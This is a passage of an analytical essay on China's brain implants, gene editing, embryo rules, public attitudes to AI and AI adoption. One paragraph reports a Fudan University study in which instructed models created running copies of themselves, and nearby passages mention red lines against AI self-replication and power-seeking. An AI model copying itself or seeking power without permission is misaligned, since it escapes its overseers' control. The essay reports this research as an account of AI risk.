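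NEO has better data. China's medical regulator approved it on 13 March 2026 for people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, and a Shanghai hospital performed the first commercial implant on 13 July. Yicai Global reports that a year after surgery, 81.3% of trial participants had significantly better use of their arms and hands even without the glove. The trial was probably small, since 81.3% matches 13 out of 16 participants or 26 out of 32. Patients also practised hand movements for months, and without a comparison group that practised as much, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the implant.

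The same problem affects Beinao-1, a brain implant that a Beijing research institute developed with its own spin-off company. Xinhua's *Brain to regain* (2026) describes a man who had been unable to move his legs for years and now walks with braces and crutches. His treatment combined Beinao-1 with a spinal cord stimulator and an exoskeleton. Spinal stimulators alone have helped some paralysed people walk, so his recovery can't be credited to the brain implant.

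Even the number of Beinao-1 patients is uncertain. Xinhua reported nearly 30 in June, but two weeks later the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Beinao No.1 BCI System Completes 16 Implantations* (2026) reported 16. The larger figure may include temporary implants. Xinhua's total of 65,000 hours of use averages about three months per patient if there were 30, which is too short to learn much about long-term safety. The government nevertheless plans to start pilots in leading hospitals across the country by 2027, according to China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026).

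By early December 2026, around 120 people in China had lived with a BCI implant for more than a month. Several hundred thousand used non-invasive devices, which can be anything from hospital rehabilitation equipment to a headband.

### Is China ahead of Neuralink?

China is ahead in approvals and probably in patients. It has 120 patients, several times the 21 Neuralink had in January, although Neuralink is one company, has probably added patients since, and makes a more complicated device. Space Daily's *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink* (2026) stresses that NEO's sensors rest on the membrane covering the brain, while Neuralink's pierce the cortex. NEO is easier to prove safe because it never touches brain tissue.

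Whether NEO is the first also depends on what counts as a BCI. In 2013 the American regulator approved NeuroPace's implant, which detects the start of an epileptic seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. In 2025 it cleared Precision Neuroscience's electrodes for use of up to 30 days. NEO seems to be the first implant on sale for long-term use that lets patients control something outside the body, which is a narrower claim than the headlines suggest.

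American research is well ahead of Chinese research in what implants can do. Xinhua reports that Beinao-1 can decode nearly 100 common Chinese words from patients who have lost their speech. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a system with 256 electrodes in the cortex let a man with motor neurone disease choose from 125,000 English words, with about 97% accuracy. Chinese and English are hard to compare directly, but differences between the languages do not explain a more than thousandfold gap in vocabulary.

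State commitment has worked quickly here partly because the state controls much of the process. The government can choose a cautious design, fund it, speed up its review, and tell public hospitals to offer it. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that another company, NeuroXess, entered the regulator's special review programme in July. The health insurance agency had created billing categories for BCI surgery in 2025, before there was a product to bill for. AGI has no equivalent process, because a regulator cannot create a frontier model by approving it.

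None of these implants makes a healthy person more capable. Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at about 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. At that speed, a healthy person would undergo brain surgery for a device slightly slower than a mouse. Faster devices may change this, but the current one would first need more than 14 buyers.

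### The China Brain Project

China's national brain research programme, usually called the China Brain Project, began in 2021 after years of planning, with a budget of about 5 billion yuan over five years. Its central aim is to work out how neural circuits produce thought. It also covers brain-inspired AI and the treatment of brain diseases.

Some people hope that mapping the brain will eventually allow brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in enough detail for a computer to run it. In 2023 Chinese scientists, including a team from the gene-sequencing company BGI, published an atlas of the macaque cortex that sorted its cells into 264 types across 143 regions. The project relies heavily on monkeys, and China has been more willing than Western countries to expand research on them. The atlas records where each type of cell is found, but emulation would also require a map of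 which cells connect to which.

By 2024, an international team led from Princeton University had produced the largest complete wiring diagram of an adult brain, that of a fruit fly with about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. Scanning one cubic millimetre of mouse brain finely enough to see the connections produced 1.6 petabytes of data. At that rate, scanning a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would produce about 2 million petabytes. A wiring diagram alone would not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

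The China Brain Project is nowhere near supporting human brain emulation, and its planners haven't made that a goal. Its brain maps are more likely to help doctors place electrodes or find the cells involved in a disease.

### BGI's search for intelligence genes

BGI was the world's largest gene-sequencing organisation when it set up a cognitive genomics unit in 2010. Sloan (2013), a critic of the work, called the company "nominally private" and said half its funding came from the Shenzhen city government. Zhao Bowen, a teenager who had left one of Beijing's best schools to work at BGI, ran the unit. Stephen Hsu, a physicist then at the University of Oregon, became his main foreign partner.

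The team first planned to compare the genomes of 1,000 Chinese adults with IQs above 145 with those of 1,000 randomly chosen people, according to Discover's *Building a harmonious society through genomics*. By early 2013 it had about 2,200 DNA samples and more than 100 sequencing machines, as Naik (2013) reported in *A Genetic Code for Genius?*. Many samples came from very able Americans. Zhao did not expect to find a single gene for intelligence. He told MIT Technology Review, for its profile *Bowen Zhao*, that thousands of genes probably had small effects.

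If so, a researcher can estimate the effect of each genetic variant and add them up:

genetic score = sum over all variants of (effect of the variant × number of copies the person carries)

Parents using IVF could then calculate a score for each embryo and choose the one with the highest. This prospect caused alarm abroad. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had given his own DNA to the project, wrote in January 2013 that embryo selection might raise IQ within Chinese families by 5 to 15 points per generation. He thought that after a couple of generations it would be "game over for Western global competitiveness". The magazine article *Why Are Some People So Smart?* (2013) had a subtitle about "a generation of superbabies". Shanks (2013) mocked the project's timetable in the title of his February commentary, *"Genius Genes" to be Named in Three Months*.

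BGI does not appear to have published the promised list of genes. In an online forum thread, *Cognitive genomics research at BGI*, edpell relayed news from the company of a long delay and the lead researcher's departure, but a forum post is a weak source.

The study was also too small. In 2013 a mostly European and American group compared the genes and schooling of about 126,000 people and found just three reliable variants, each explaining about 0.02% of the differences in education. A rough formula for how visible such a variant would be in BGI's data is

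signal ≈ number of people × share of differences explained × (standard deviations above average)²

BGI's 2,000 people were about 3.2 standard deviations above average, an IQ of 148. In a sample like that, a variant that explains 0.02% of the variation in IQ gives a signal of about 4 (2,000 × 0.0002 × 3.2²). Geneticists who test millions of variants at once need a signal of about 30 to rule out chance, so BGI could have succeeded only if rare variants with much larger effects existed. Robert Plomin, a psychologist in London who had supplied DNA to the project, later co-wrote a study of about 1,400 exceptionally able people. None of the individual variants it tested was reliably linked to intelligence.

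The project is a good test of the idea that permissive attitudes give China an advantage. Zhao told Discover that such research was controversial "more so elsewhere than in China". He had public money, the best machines and little opposition, but the project failed because the genetic effects were tiny and nobody had enough data. Researchers in the West, where attitudes were supposedly less permissive, later collected samples of more than a million people. A 2019 study estimated that even with scores based on those samples, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average one.

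### He Jiankui

BGI only aimed to read genes, but in November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had changed them in embryos and that twin girls had been born. A third girl was born later. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' fathers had HIV, but clinics already had safe ways to prevent infection, so the girls took on the risk of unintended changes for very little medical benefit. They can also pass the changes on to their own children.

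The state had helped He's career. *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing* (Goodyear, 2023) reports that a government programme for foreign-educated talent recruited him at 28. WABE's *Gene-Editing Scientist's 'Actions Are A Product Of Modern China'* reports that state television featured him in a series on Chinese science in 2017, though the coverage celebrated a sequencing machine. These facts don't show that officials knew about the embryos, but they suggest that the system rewarded bold claims without checking them very carefully.

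He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him about $430,000. GWU's *A scientist wrongfully imprisoned?* recounts that the court found he had forged ethics documents and misled doctors into implanting the embryos. Michigan Public's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023) describes him attempting a comeback from a nearly empty shared office outside Beijing. He later told an interviewer that the government had taken his passport, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. *Baby Maker* (Mullin, 2026) reports that he hopes to modify embryos again.

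### The rules on editing embryos

He's work broke a ban on genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction that had been in China's standards for fertility clinics since 2003, but the penalties were weak. Three months after his announcement, the health ministry drafted tighter controls on gene editing and other risky technologies (Mak, 2019, *Chinese regulators issue new rules after CRISPR scandal 'wake-up call'*). In 2021 an amendment to the criminal law made implanting an edited or cloned embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison.

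A national ethics guideline of July 2024 went further and ruled out all clinical research on germline editing, which changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos. Caixin's *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024) translates the guideline's description of such research as "irresponsible and not allowed". The ban starts with the word "currently", and the guideline calls for more analysis of the risks and benefits before such research goes ahead.

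The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) sets the latest rules for new biomedical techniques and has been in force since 1 May 2026. A hospital that carries out prohibited research faces a fine of 1 to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal income if that income reaches 1 million yuan. The people responsible can be banned from such research for 10 years or for life.

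The regulation lists implanting an altered embryo as one kind of clinical research and does not explicitly prohibit embryo editing, but it bars any research that other rules forbid or that raises significant ethical issues. It also requires hospitals to keep records permanently when research involves offspring. If the ethics committee changed its position and the legislature amended the criminal law, the procedure for supervising trials would already be in place.

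### Treatment trials and their dangers

China has been much more permissive about gene editing that treats a patient without affecting later generations. Doctors at major hospitals could test some new therapies after a local review, without approval from the national drug regulator. This made early trials fast and cheap and helped the biotech industry grow.

It also made it easier to hide a child's death. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after experimental gene editing for a condition that did not threaten her life. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that the lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, left her out of a paper in *Nature*, and that the hospital paid a modest fine. The public learned of her death from the journal *Science* and the website Retraction Watch in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child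 dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that investigators later found that the researchers had not reported warning signs in monkeys and that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial without enough safety evidence. In November the authorities fired two researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years.

The new regulation limits trials to top-tier hospitals, and Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) describes further draft rules against institutions that profit from experimental treatments. But a hospital's own committees still decide whether a trial can begin. The hospital then has five working days to notify the national health authorities, who can then stop the trial. A committee like the one in Shanghai could therefore repeat the same mistake. In *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About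 Its Biotech Industry* (2026), the journalist Jane Qiu also doubts that regulation alone will be enough.

### Where China draws the line

China's rules favor medicine over enhancement, but not consistently. The embryo ban covers cures for inherited diseases as well as attempts to raise IQ. The government's 2024 ethics guideline for BCIs allows some work on devices for healthy people, such as those meant to improve attention or memory, if there is strict regulation and a clear benefit. The ministries' BCI policy also encourages uses in factories and consumer goods.

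The rules fit better with a distinction between changes that affect one person and changes that their descendants inherit. An adult can agree to an implant and usually have it removed, whereas a heritable edit is made without the child's consent and can't be recalled from later generations. Embarrassment probably matters too, since Beijing tightened its rules after foreign scientists condemned He, and it punished Zilong Qiu only after foreign journalists exposed him. China does limit post-human technology, but officials sometimes enforce the limits late.

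The United States is not clearly stricter than China. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that implant edited embryos, but private American companies are working towards such trials. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that a newer technique called base editing may make engineered embryos possible. Hsu co-founded one of the first companies to offer genetic scores for embryos, in New Jersey in 2017, and by 2025 other American companies were offering to rank embryos by predicted intelligence, a service Miller had expected from China. Chinese fertility clinics are allowed to test embryos only for medical reasons, so a Chinese couple who wanted that ranking would have to go to America.

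## Public and elite attitudes to AI and post-human technology

The belief that Chinese culture raises fewer objections to radical technology has more support for AI than for altering people. In the main recent surveys, Chinese respondents are far more positive about AI than Americans, but the surveys probably exaggerate the difference, and there is little evidence that these attitudes make Chinese AI more capable. The two publics look much more alike in their views on altering people. American companies now sell the embryo rankings that Geoffrey Miller expected from China, which also fits poorly with the belief.

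### What the surveys found

Most of the direct comparisons come from two companies that poll online. Ipsos, a French polling company, asks people whether products and services that use AI make them excited. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI, which uses the data. The American public relations firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). The table's first row is from Ipsos, as reported in 凤凰网's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), and the rest are from Edelman.

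| Answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make me excited | 84% | 38% |
| I trust AI (6 or higher on a 9-point scale) | 87% | 32% |
| I am "enthusiastic" or "passionate" about the growing use of AI | 54% | 17% |
| I am "resistant" or "hesitant" about the growing use of AI | 10% | 49% |
| People like me will be left behind by generative AI | 26% | 54% |
| Generative AI will improve most people's working lives | 71% | 40% |
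| I use AI in my job at least weekly (employees only) | 60% | 37% |

Edelman says the people in the fourth row "reject" AI, which is too strong, since hesitant people may just be waiting to see how it turns out. Even the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents were less likely to expect to be left behind (36%) than the richest quarter of Americans (47%).

The best American data come from Pew Research Center (2026), which asked 3,488 adults in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% felt both equally. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) has no comparable figure for China, which was not among its 25 countries. Foreign organisations need official approval to run social surveys in China and must use licensed local firms, which discourages careful pollsters.

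Chinese respondents also worry about AI, but most seem to see the risks and still think it is worth it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) found that 67% were concerned about bad outcomes from AI and 51% had experienced or seen some. Yet 92% accepted or approved of AI, and only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

### How much of the gap is real?

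Ipsos warns that its online respondents in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Edelman set quotas in China for age, gender and region but not for education or income, so its sample could also overrepresent educated and affluent people. This can't explain the whole gap between China and the US, though. Even if the panel missed the kind of people who make up 30% of Chinese adults, and those people trusted AI no more than Americans do, the national figure would be about 70% (0.7 × 87 + 0.3 × 32), still more than twice the American one.

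A bigger problem is that Chinese respondents rated nearly everything highly in Edelman's survey. 87% trusted AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI, 83% trusted chief executives and 84% trusted influencers who post about technology. In the United States, 53% trusted researchers, but only 27% trusted chief executives and 27% influencers. It is hard to believe that Chinese people consider influencers about as reliable as scientists. Many probably gave agreeable answers out of habit, which would also raise the figure for trust in AI.

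Fear may also affect how people in China answer surveys. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders and regulators on AI, but left those questions out in China. Political scientists can estimate how much people hide with a list experiment. They give one group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit to it individually. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used this method and found that support for the Communist Party was between 50% and 70%, compared with over 90% when people were asked directly.

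Subtracting the same 20 to 40 points from Chinese trust in AI would leave it at 47% to 67%. That is probably too large a discount, because criticising a chatbot is much safer than criticising the Party. But the state promotes AI heavily, and some respondents may think approval is the correct answer. The Chinese figure also varies considerably between surveys. An earlier Edelman survey cited by 凤凰网 put it at 72%, 15 points below the October figure, while the American figure was 32% both times. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 or a different sample might explain some of the rise.

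After these corrections, Chinese respondents would still be clearly more positive than Americans. Economic growth could explain the gap without any appeal to culture. Real output per person in China rose more than fivefold between 2000 and 2023, while in the United States it rose by about a third. People whose lives improved as each new technology arrived have good reason to expect the next one to help. In September, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) offered a similar explanation, citing practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Xinhua is state media, however, and has an incentive to prefer explanations that credit the government.

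Survey results from other countries fit economic growth better than culture as an explanation for attitudes to AI. Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that people in emerging economies generally trust AI more than people in rich ones do. Brazil has no Confucian tradition, yet 67% of Brazilians trusted AI in Edelman's survey, about twice the American share. South Korea has a strong Confucian tradition but is also rich. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that roughly seven in ten or more South Koreans expect AI to lead to job losses over the next 20 years, much the same as Americans and Australians.

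Current job prospects are a weaker explanation. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, attributes this difference to the economic outlook and job prospects in each country. But Chinese youth unemployment reached 18.9% in August 2025, well above the American rate, even though the Chinese figure excludes students. Young people in China may be comparing their lives with their parents' rather than judging by the current job market.

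American opinion of AI has also shifted faster than any culture could change. Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% were the following August. Chinese opinion could presumably turn as quickly if a lot of office workers started losing their jobs to AI.

### What Chinese enthusiasts mean by AGI

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has called China "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is convinced that AI is important but not fixated on building general intelligence.

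Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes the "Way to AGI" wiki, which has had more than 2 million visitors and whose community claims 8 million members. The wiki offers lessons on making chatbots, a great deal of advice on selling them, and contests with prizes of about 15,000 yuan. Only two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, and both are by the same author. It recommends 129 foreign sources, of which Qian counts three as explicitly about AGI, including Ben Goertzel. The community is not a random sample of Chinese AI enthusiasts, and serious researchers presumably talk elsewhere, but its size makes it hard to argue that popular interest in "AGI" shows popular support for building it.

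Censorship makes the rest of the public debate hard to assess. In April 2025 American forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which competition between the United States and China leads to superintelligence within a few years. Two mainstream Chinese news sites carried an article about it within days but left out everything about China. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a discussion of the scenario got about 155,000 views. Some users took the forecast seriously, others called it half science fiction, and many objected to its portrayal of China as the villain. The government did not block the original website, which suggests that officials either did not notice it or did not object to it.

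### Altered people and machine minds

Few comparable surveys cover human enhancement, but the best two, from China and the US, suggest similar attitudes. In 2018 researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou asked more than 4,700 people in China about gene editing. Over 60% supported it for treating or preventing disease, but most opposed using it to raise intelligence, improve athletic ability or change skin colour. The same year Pew asked Americans about changing a baby's genes, and 72% considered it appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60% for reducing the risk of later disease, and only 19% for making the baby more intelligent. The wording differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but in both countries most respondents accepted medical uses and not enhancement.

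Chinese specialists have been more accepting of the state's involvement. *Chinese geneticists' views of ethical issues in genetic testing and screening* (Mao, 1998) reports that 86% of the 255 Chinese geneticists surveyed wanted the government to require genetic tests before marriage. Chinese law at the time required a medical check-up before marriage, so respondents may have been endorsing something familiar. The government made the check-up voluntary in 2003.

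Public attitudes to embryo selection for intelligence are better documented in the United States than in China. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer et al., 2023) asked Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF and could choose an embryo with a better chance of getting into a top university. About 38% said they would be more likely than not to do so. Nobody seems to have asked a national sample in China the same question, so the claim that Chinese parents would rush to use the technology is based mostly on their reputation.

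Some studies find a cultural difference in how people relate to machines. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues asked Chinese and American respondents to imagine their ideal AI. The Chinese respondents thought it less important to control the AI and more important to feel connected to it than European Americans did. African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups, so nationality alone doesn't explain the pattern. The samples were small, and wanting a friendlier assistant is very different from accepting a machine more powerful than oneself.

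There is even less evidence about Chinese views on machine consciousness. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, found in 2023 that about a fifth of American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. A Chinese survey with the same wording would be an easy test of whether people there are more likely than Americans to believe this.

### Is there a softer line between humans and other beings?

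Several Chinese philosophers think China's intellectual traditions help explain why fear of AI is milder there. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, collected their essays in *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021). She has argued that the difference is partly due to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought, which does not put humans at the centre of the world. On this view, a person is one participant in an order that includes heaven, earth and everything else. If no special soul separates humans from the rest, building a thinking machine does not violate anything sacred.

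Many classical texts support this view. The Daoist *Zhuangzi*, most of it over 2,000 years old, says that "the ten thousand things and I are one". The Confucian thinker Mencius wrote that people differ only slightly from animals, and the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai called all things his companions. Zhanran, an eighth-century Buddhist monk, argued that even walls and stones have Buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening. Daoists also had a tradition of trying to become more than human. Ge Hong, a fourth-century alchemist, collected recipes for immortality and quoted the saying that "my life is up to me, not to Heaven". Some of these recipes used mercury, and similar elixirs poisoned several Tang emperors.

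But the same traditions contain the opposite view, sometimes in the same passage. Mencius goes on to say that ordinary people lose the slight difference between humans and animals while the noble person preserves it, so Mencius was defending the distinction. Xunzi, another early Confucian, ranked things by the qualities they have. Fire and water have energy but no life, plants have life but no awareness, and animals have awareness but no sense of right. Humans have all four, so he called them the noblest things under heaven. A clever machine without a sense of right would rank below a person on his scale.

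The *Zhuangzi* also has a story about a gardener who carries water to his plants in a jar. A passing disciple of Confucius recommends a lever that would take far less effort. The gardener says he knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on machines develop a "machine heart". On enhancement, the Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that people receive their bodies from their parents and must not harm them. The Hong Kong philosopher Ruiping Fan applied this kind of reasoning in *A Confucian Reflection on Genetic Enhancement* (2010). He treats a child as a gift that comes through the family's ancestors, which lets Confucians accept some enhancements and reject others.

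Living philosophers disagree as well. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned in 2018 that an AI able to reflect on itself and change its own rules could end human history as we know it. Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, rejects the idea that traditional Chinese thought guides Chinese engineers today. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he writes that nineteenth-century reformers hoped to import Western machines as tools while keeping Chinese thought intact. He thinks they failed because adopting the machines also meant adopting the worldview that came with them.

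The cultural argument has also been used to explain opposite outcomes. In 1915 the German sociologist Max Weber argued that Confucianism taught people to adapt to the world rather than master it, and used this to explain why China had not developed modern capitalism. Others now use the same tradition to explain why China is advancing so quickly. Attributing Chinese people's views on chatbots to the *Zhuangzi* also stereotypes them, since most have never read it and the Party spent decades attacking Confucius. One could just as easily attribute Silicon Valley's attitudes to La Mettrie, the French physician who called man a machine in 1747.

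I think the texts show that Chinese thinkers have good intellectual resources for welcoming machine minds if they want to, but not that the public welcomes them. Surveys have barely begun to test whether it does.

### Company leaders, scientists and Marxists

Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, made the boldest Chinese statement about superintelligence at the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025. He said AGI was certain to arrive and was only a starting point. He described three stages in which AI first learns from human writing, then acts in the world by using tools, and finally improves itself until it surpasses people. In the third stage, AI would need to gather its own data from the physical world and learn from the results without human help. He hoped superintelligence would cure diseases and discover new materials.

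The speech, which Johnson cites as a sign of Beijing's thinking, also promoted Alibaba's cloud business. Wu said the company would add to the 380 billion yuan it had already promised to spend on AI infrastructure over three years, and its shares jumped that day. Still, the speech is good evidence that a Chinese executive can openly aim for superintelligence without getting into trouble, which was less obvious in 2021, when Goertzel thought the government feared AGI.

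Some of China's most respected scientists want to slow AI development. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, joined Western researchers in Beijing in March 2024 to propose red lines that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without permission or seeking power. In October 2025, a month after Wu's speech, Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

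A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested one of the red lines in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). The researchers gave two open-weight models software for using a computer and told each to create a running copy of itself. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Because the models were told to copy themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether they would do so without being instructed.

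Some people at AI companies are also pessimistic. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at a government-backed conference in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten some jobs within five to ten years and most work within 20, but he did not propose that DeepSeek stop developing AI.

Marxist critics of accelerationism raise a different objection. Accelerationism is the belief that people should speed up technological change, either to get beyond capitalism or to let it run wherever it leads. Nick Land, the British philosopher most associated with the second version, wrote that "Neo-China arrives from the future" before he moved to Shanghai. In April 2026 the translator David Cowhig published an English version of a Chinese scholar's 2023 Marxist critique of accelerationism, and recommended it for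 its view of Silicon Valley figures who half welcome an AI doomsday.

The classic Marxist argument is that technology's effects depend on who owns it. Marx wrote in *Capital* that machinery in itself shortens working hours, but lengthens them when capitalists use it, so faster machines free no one while capitalists control them. This argument is useful to the Party, which says it already directs technology for the common good. A Marxist in China can therefore condemn Silicon Valley's haste and still want Chinese AI to advance quickly.

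Officials take the danger of losing control of AI seriously, at least in public statements. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, warns that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to take power from humans. Xi's insistence on human control in July 2026 is consistent with this warning. But "control" in Chinese policy also means control over what people read and what companies do, so a strict official position could reflect fear of AI escaping human control, of chatbots breaking censorship rules or of powerful billionaires. An official mainly worried about censorship might not want to limit a dangerous model that was politically obedient, whereas Yao would.

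### Could attitudes make Chinese AI more capable?

Favourable attitudes might help in four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The effect of public attitudes on adoption has the most evidence. Edelman's statistical analysis found that, other things equal, people who trusted AI were about 16 percentage points more likely to be enthusiastic about using it. Experience with AI also affects trust. In each of the other four countries, trust was at least 36 points higher among people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who saw no effect. Enthusiasm isn't essential for use, since only 17% of Americans embrace AI while 37% of employees use it every week. Wider use brings in money and feedback, which developers can use to improve their models.

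People who are eager to use AI can also be careless with it. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 78% of Chinese employees had relied on AI output at work without checking it, and 73% had made mistakes because of AI. Companies get less useful feedback from users who don't notice AI's errors.

Favourable attitudes to AI could plausibly help China recruit researchers, but this is untested. AI is a prestigious career there, which should attract good students. However, according to Qian, the people who entered a contest linked to the wiki included graphic designers and estate agents looking for new work, who are unlikely to improve a frontier model. The American public is among the most worried about AI in the world, yet American laboratories can still hire the researchers they want.

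Public opinion probably has little effect on funding. Chinese voters don't choose the people who set science budgets, and the state funds its own priorities, which favour applied AI. The views of a few rich founders, such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, matter more.

China's most likely real advantage here is weaker opposition. Data Center Watch, an American research group, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Chinese residents have far fewer ways to stop a project. However, China is short of chips rather than building permits, so for now weaker opposition mostly lets local governments build data centres that they can't fill with good processors.

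Public opposition in China can also delay a technology the state wants, if people care enough. In 2009 the agriculture ministry certified genetically modified rice and maize as safe, and the government had spent heavily on the research. But many people were afraid of the food, and although the state controlled the press, it didn't dare to go ahead with commercial planting for more than a decade. Cui and Shoemaker (2018), in *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food*, surveyed 2,063 people across China and found that 47% had a negative view of GM food, 12% had a positive one, and about 14% considered it a form of bioterrorism against China.

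## Deployment, regulation and political control

AI has met much less public resistance in China than GM food has, and officials have pushed it into factories, offices and streets. By mid-2026 roughly 30% of China's larger manufacturers used some kind of AI, though only about a tenth used large models. This use has probably helped companies that make robots and self-driving cars more than those that build general-purpose models. Political control has slowed developers and deterred investors, but there is little sign that it has made their models much less capable.

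### How use could improve AI

A company whose AI many people use earns money it can spend on research. Its engineers also see where the product fails and learn to fix problems that never came up in the laboratory. In China, wide use of AI also creates orders for Chinese chips.

The engineering gains are easiest to see in robots. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes a JAKA Robotics robot that picks parts out of bins at a headlight factory. JAKA says its engineers improved the robot on site, cutting its time per bin from 105 seconds to 28, and that setting it up for a new job now takes 57 days instead of 12 months. These are the manufacturer's own figures, but it is believable that working on site helped, because a real factory has clutter and odd parts that laboratory researchers would not think to include.

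Data is harder to reuse. A metal factory in Qingdao that makes washing machine panels now uses AI to program its production, according to Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026). Before training the system, a team of 80 spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings. The drawings are useful for making metal parts, and the factory has no obvious reason to give them to DeepSeek. Thousands of factories could build good narrow tools this way without improving any general model.

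Competition among Chinese developers keeps prices so low that even heavy use may bring in little money for research.

Wider use of AI can help Huawei sell chips, because running a trained model is less demanding than training one, and a hospital or factory can often manage with Huawei's processors. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, describes a "mix-and-match strategy" that uses foreign chips for the more advanced tasks while Huawei gradually gains customers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that China's approach is "full-stack", starting with chips and computing infrastructure. But while chips are scarce, serving more users can also slow research.

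### What the adoption figures count

The industry ministry says more than 30% of manufacturers "above designated size" use AI. These are firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million, so many of them are fairly small. Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026) reports that the ministry's chief engineer gave the figure in July for the first half of 2026. In October another ministry official repeated it in a sentence about 2025, according to 财新网.

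The 2026 date is more likely. A research centre under the ministry found that the adoption rate for AI in key manufacturing applications was 34.2% in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points from the previous year (马 and 汪, 2026, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*). The earlier rate was therefore 28.7%, just under the ministry's threshold, although the two measures may not be identical.

The centre also found that only 10.6% of larger manufacturers used large models. If the figures are comparable, about two-thirds of the firms that count as adopters use older and narrower AI, such as a camera that spots scratches. Such AI has little to do with general intelligence, but it can be very useful. On Mount Tai, where steep slopes make power lines dangerous to inspect, the local electricity company uses AI to look for 12 kinds of defect in drone photographs.

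A looser definition gives a much higher number. The newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that industrial use of AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year. Factories don't change that fast, so IDC was probably counting trials, or firms where a few employees had started using a chatbot.

The ministry's ranking of "smart factories" is a better guide to how deeply factories have adopted the technology. By mid-2026 China had more than 56,000 factories at the basic level, over 9,000 at the advanced level, more than 500 at the next level up and 15 at the top.

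Some AI adoption is for show. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, state-owned companies and local governments rushed to install its models, partly for political reasons and despite heavy debts. Singer and Sheehan compare this to the period after the 2017 AI plan, when the same kinds of organisation bought AI to show loyalty to the leadership's priorities. They call the AI+ Initiative, as it stood in mid-2025, a "policy meme", a slogan that helps people lower down raise money for projects. Arcesati similarly thinks the initiative's targets for 2027 and 2030 signal where to put effort.

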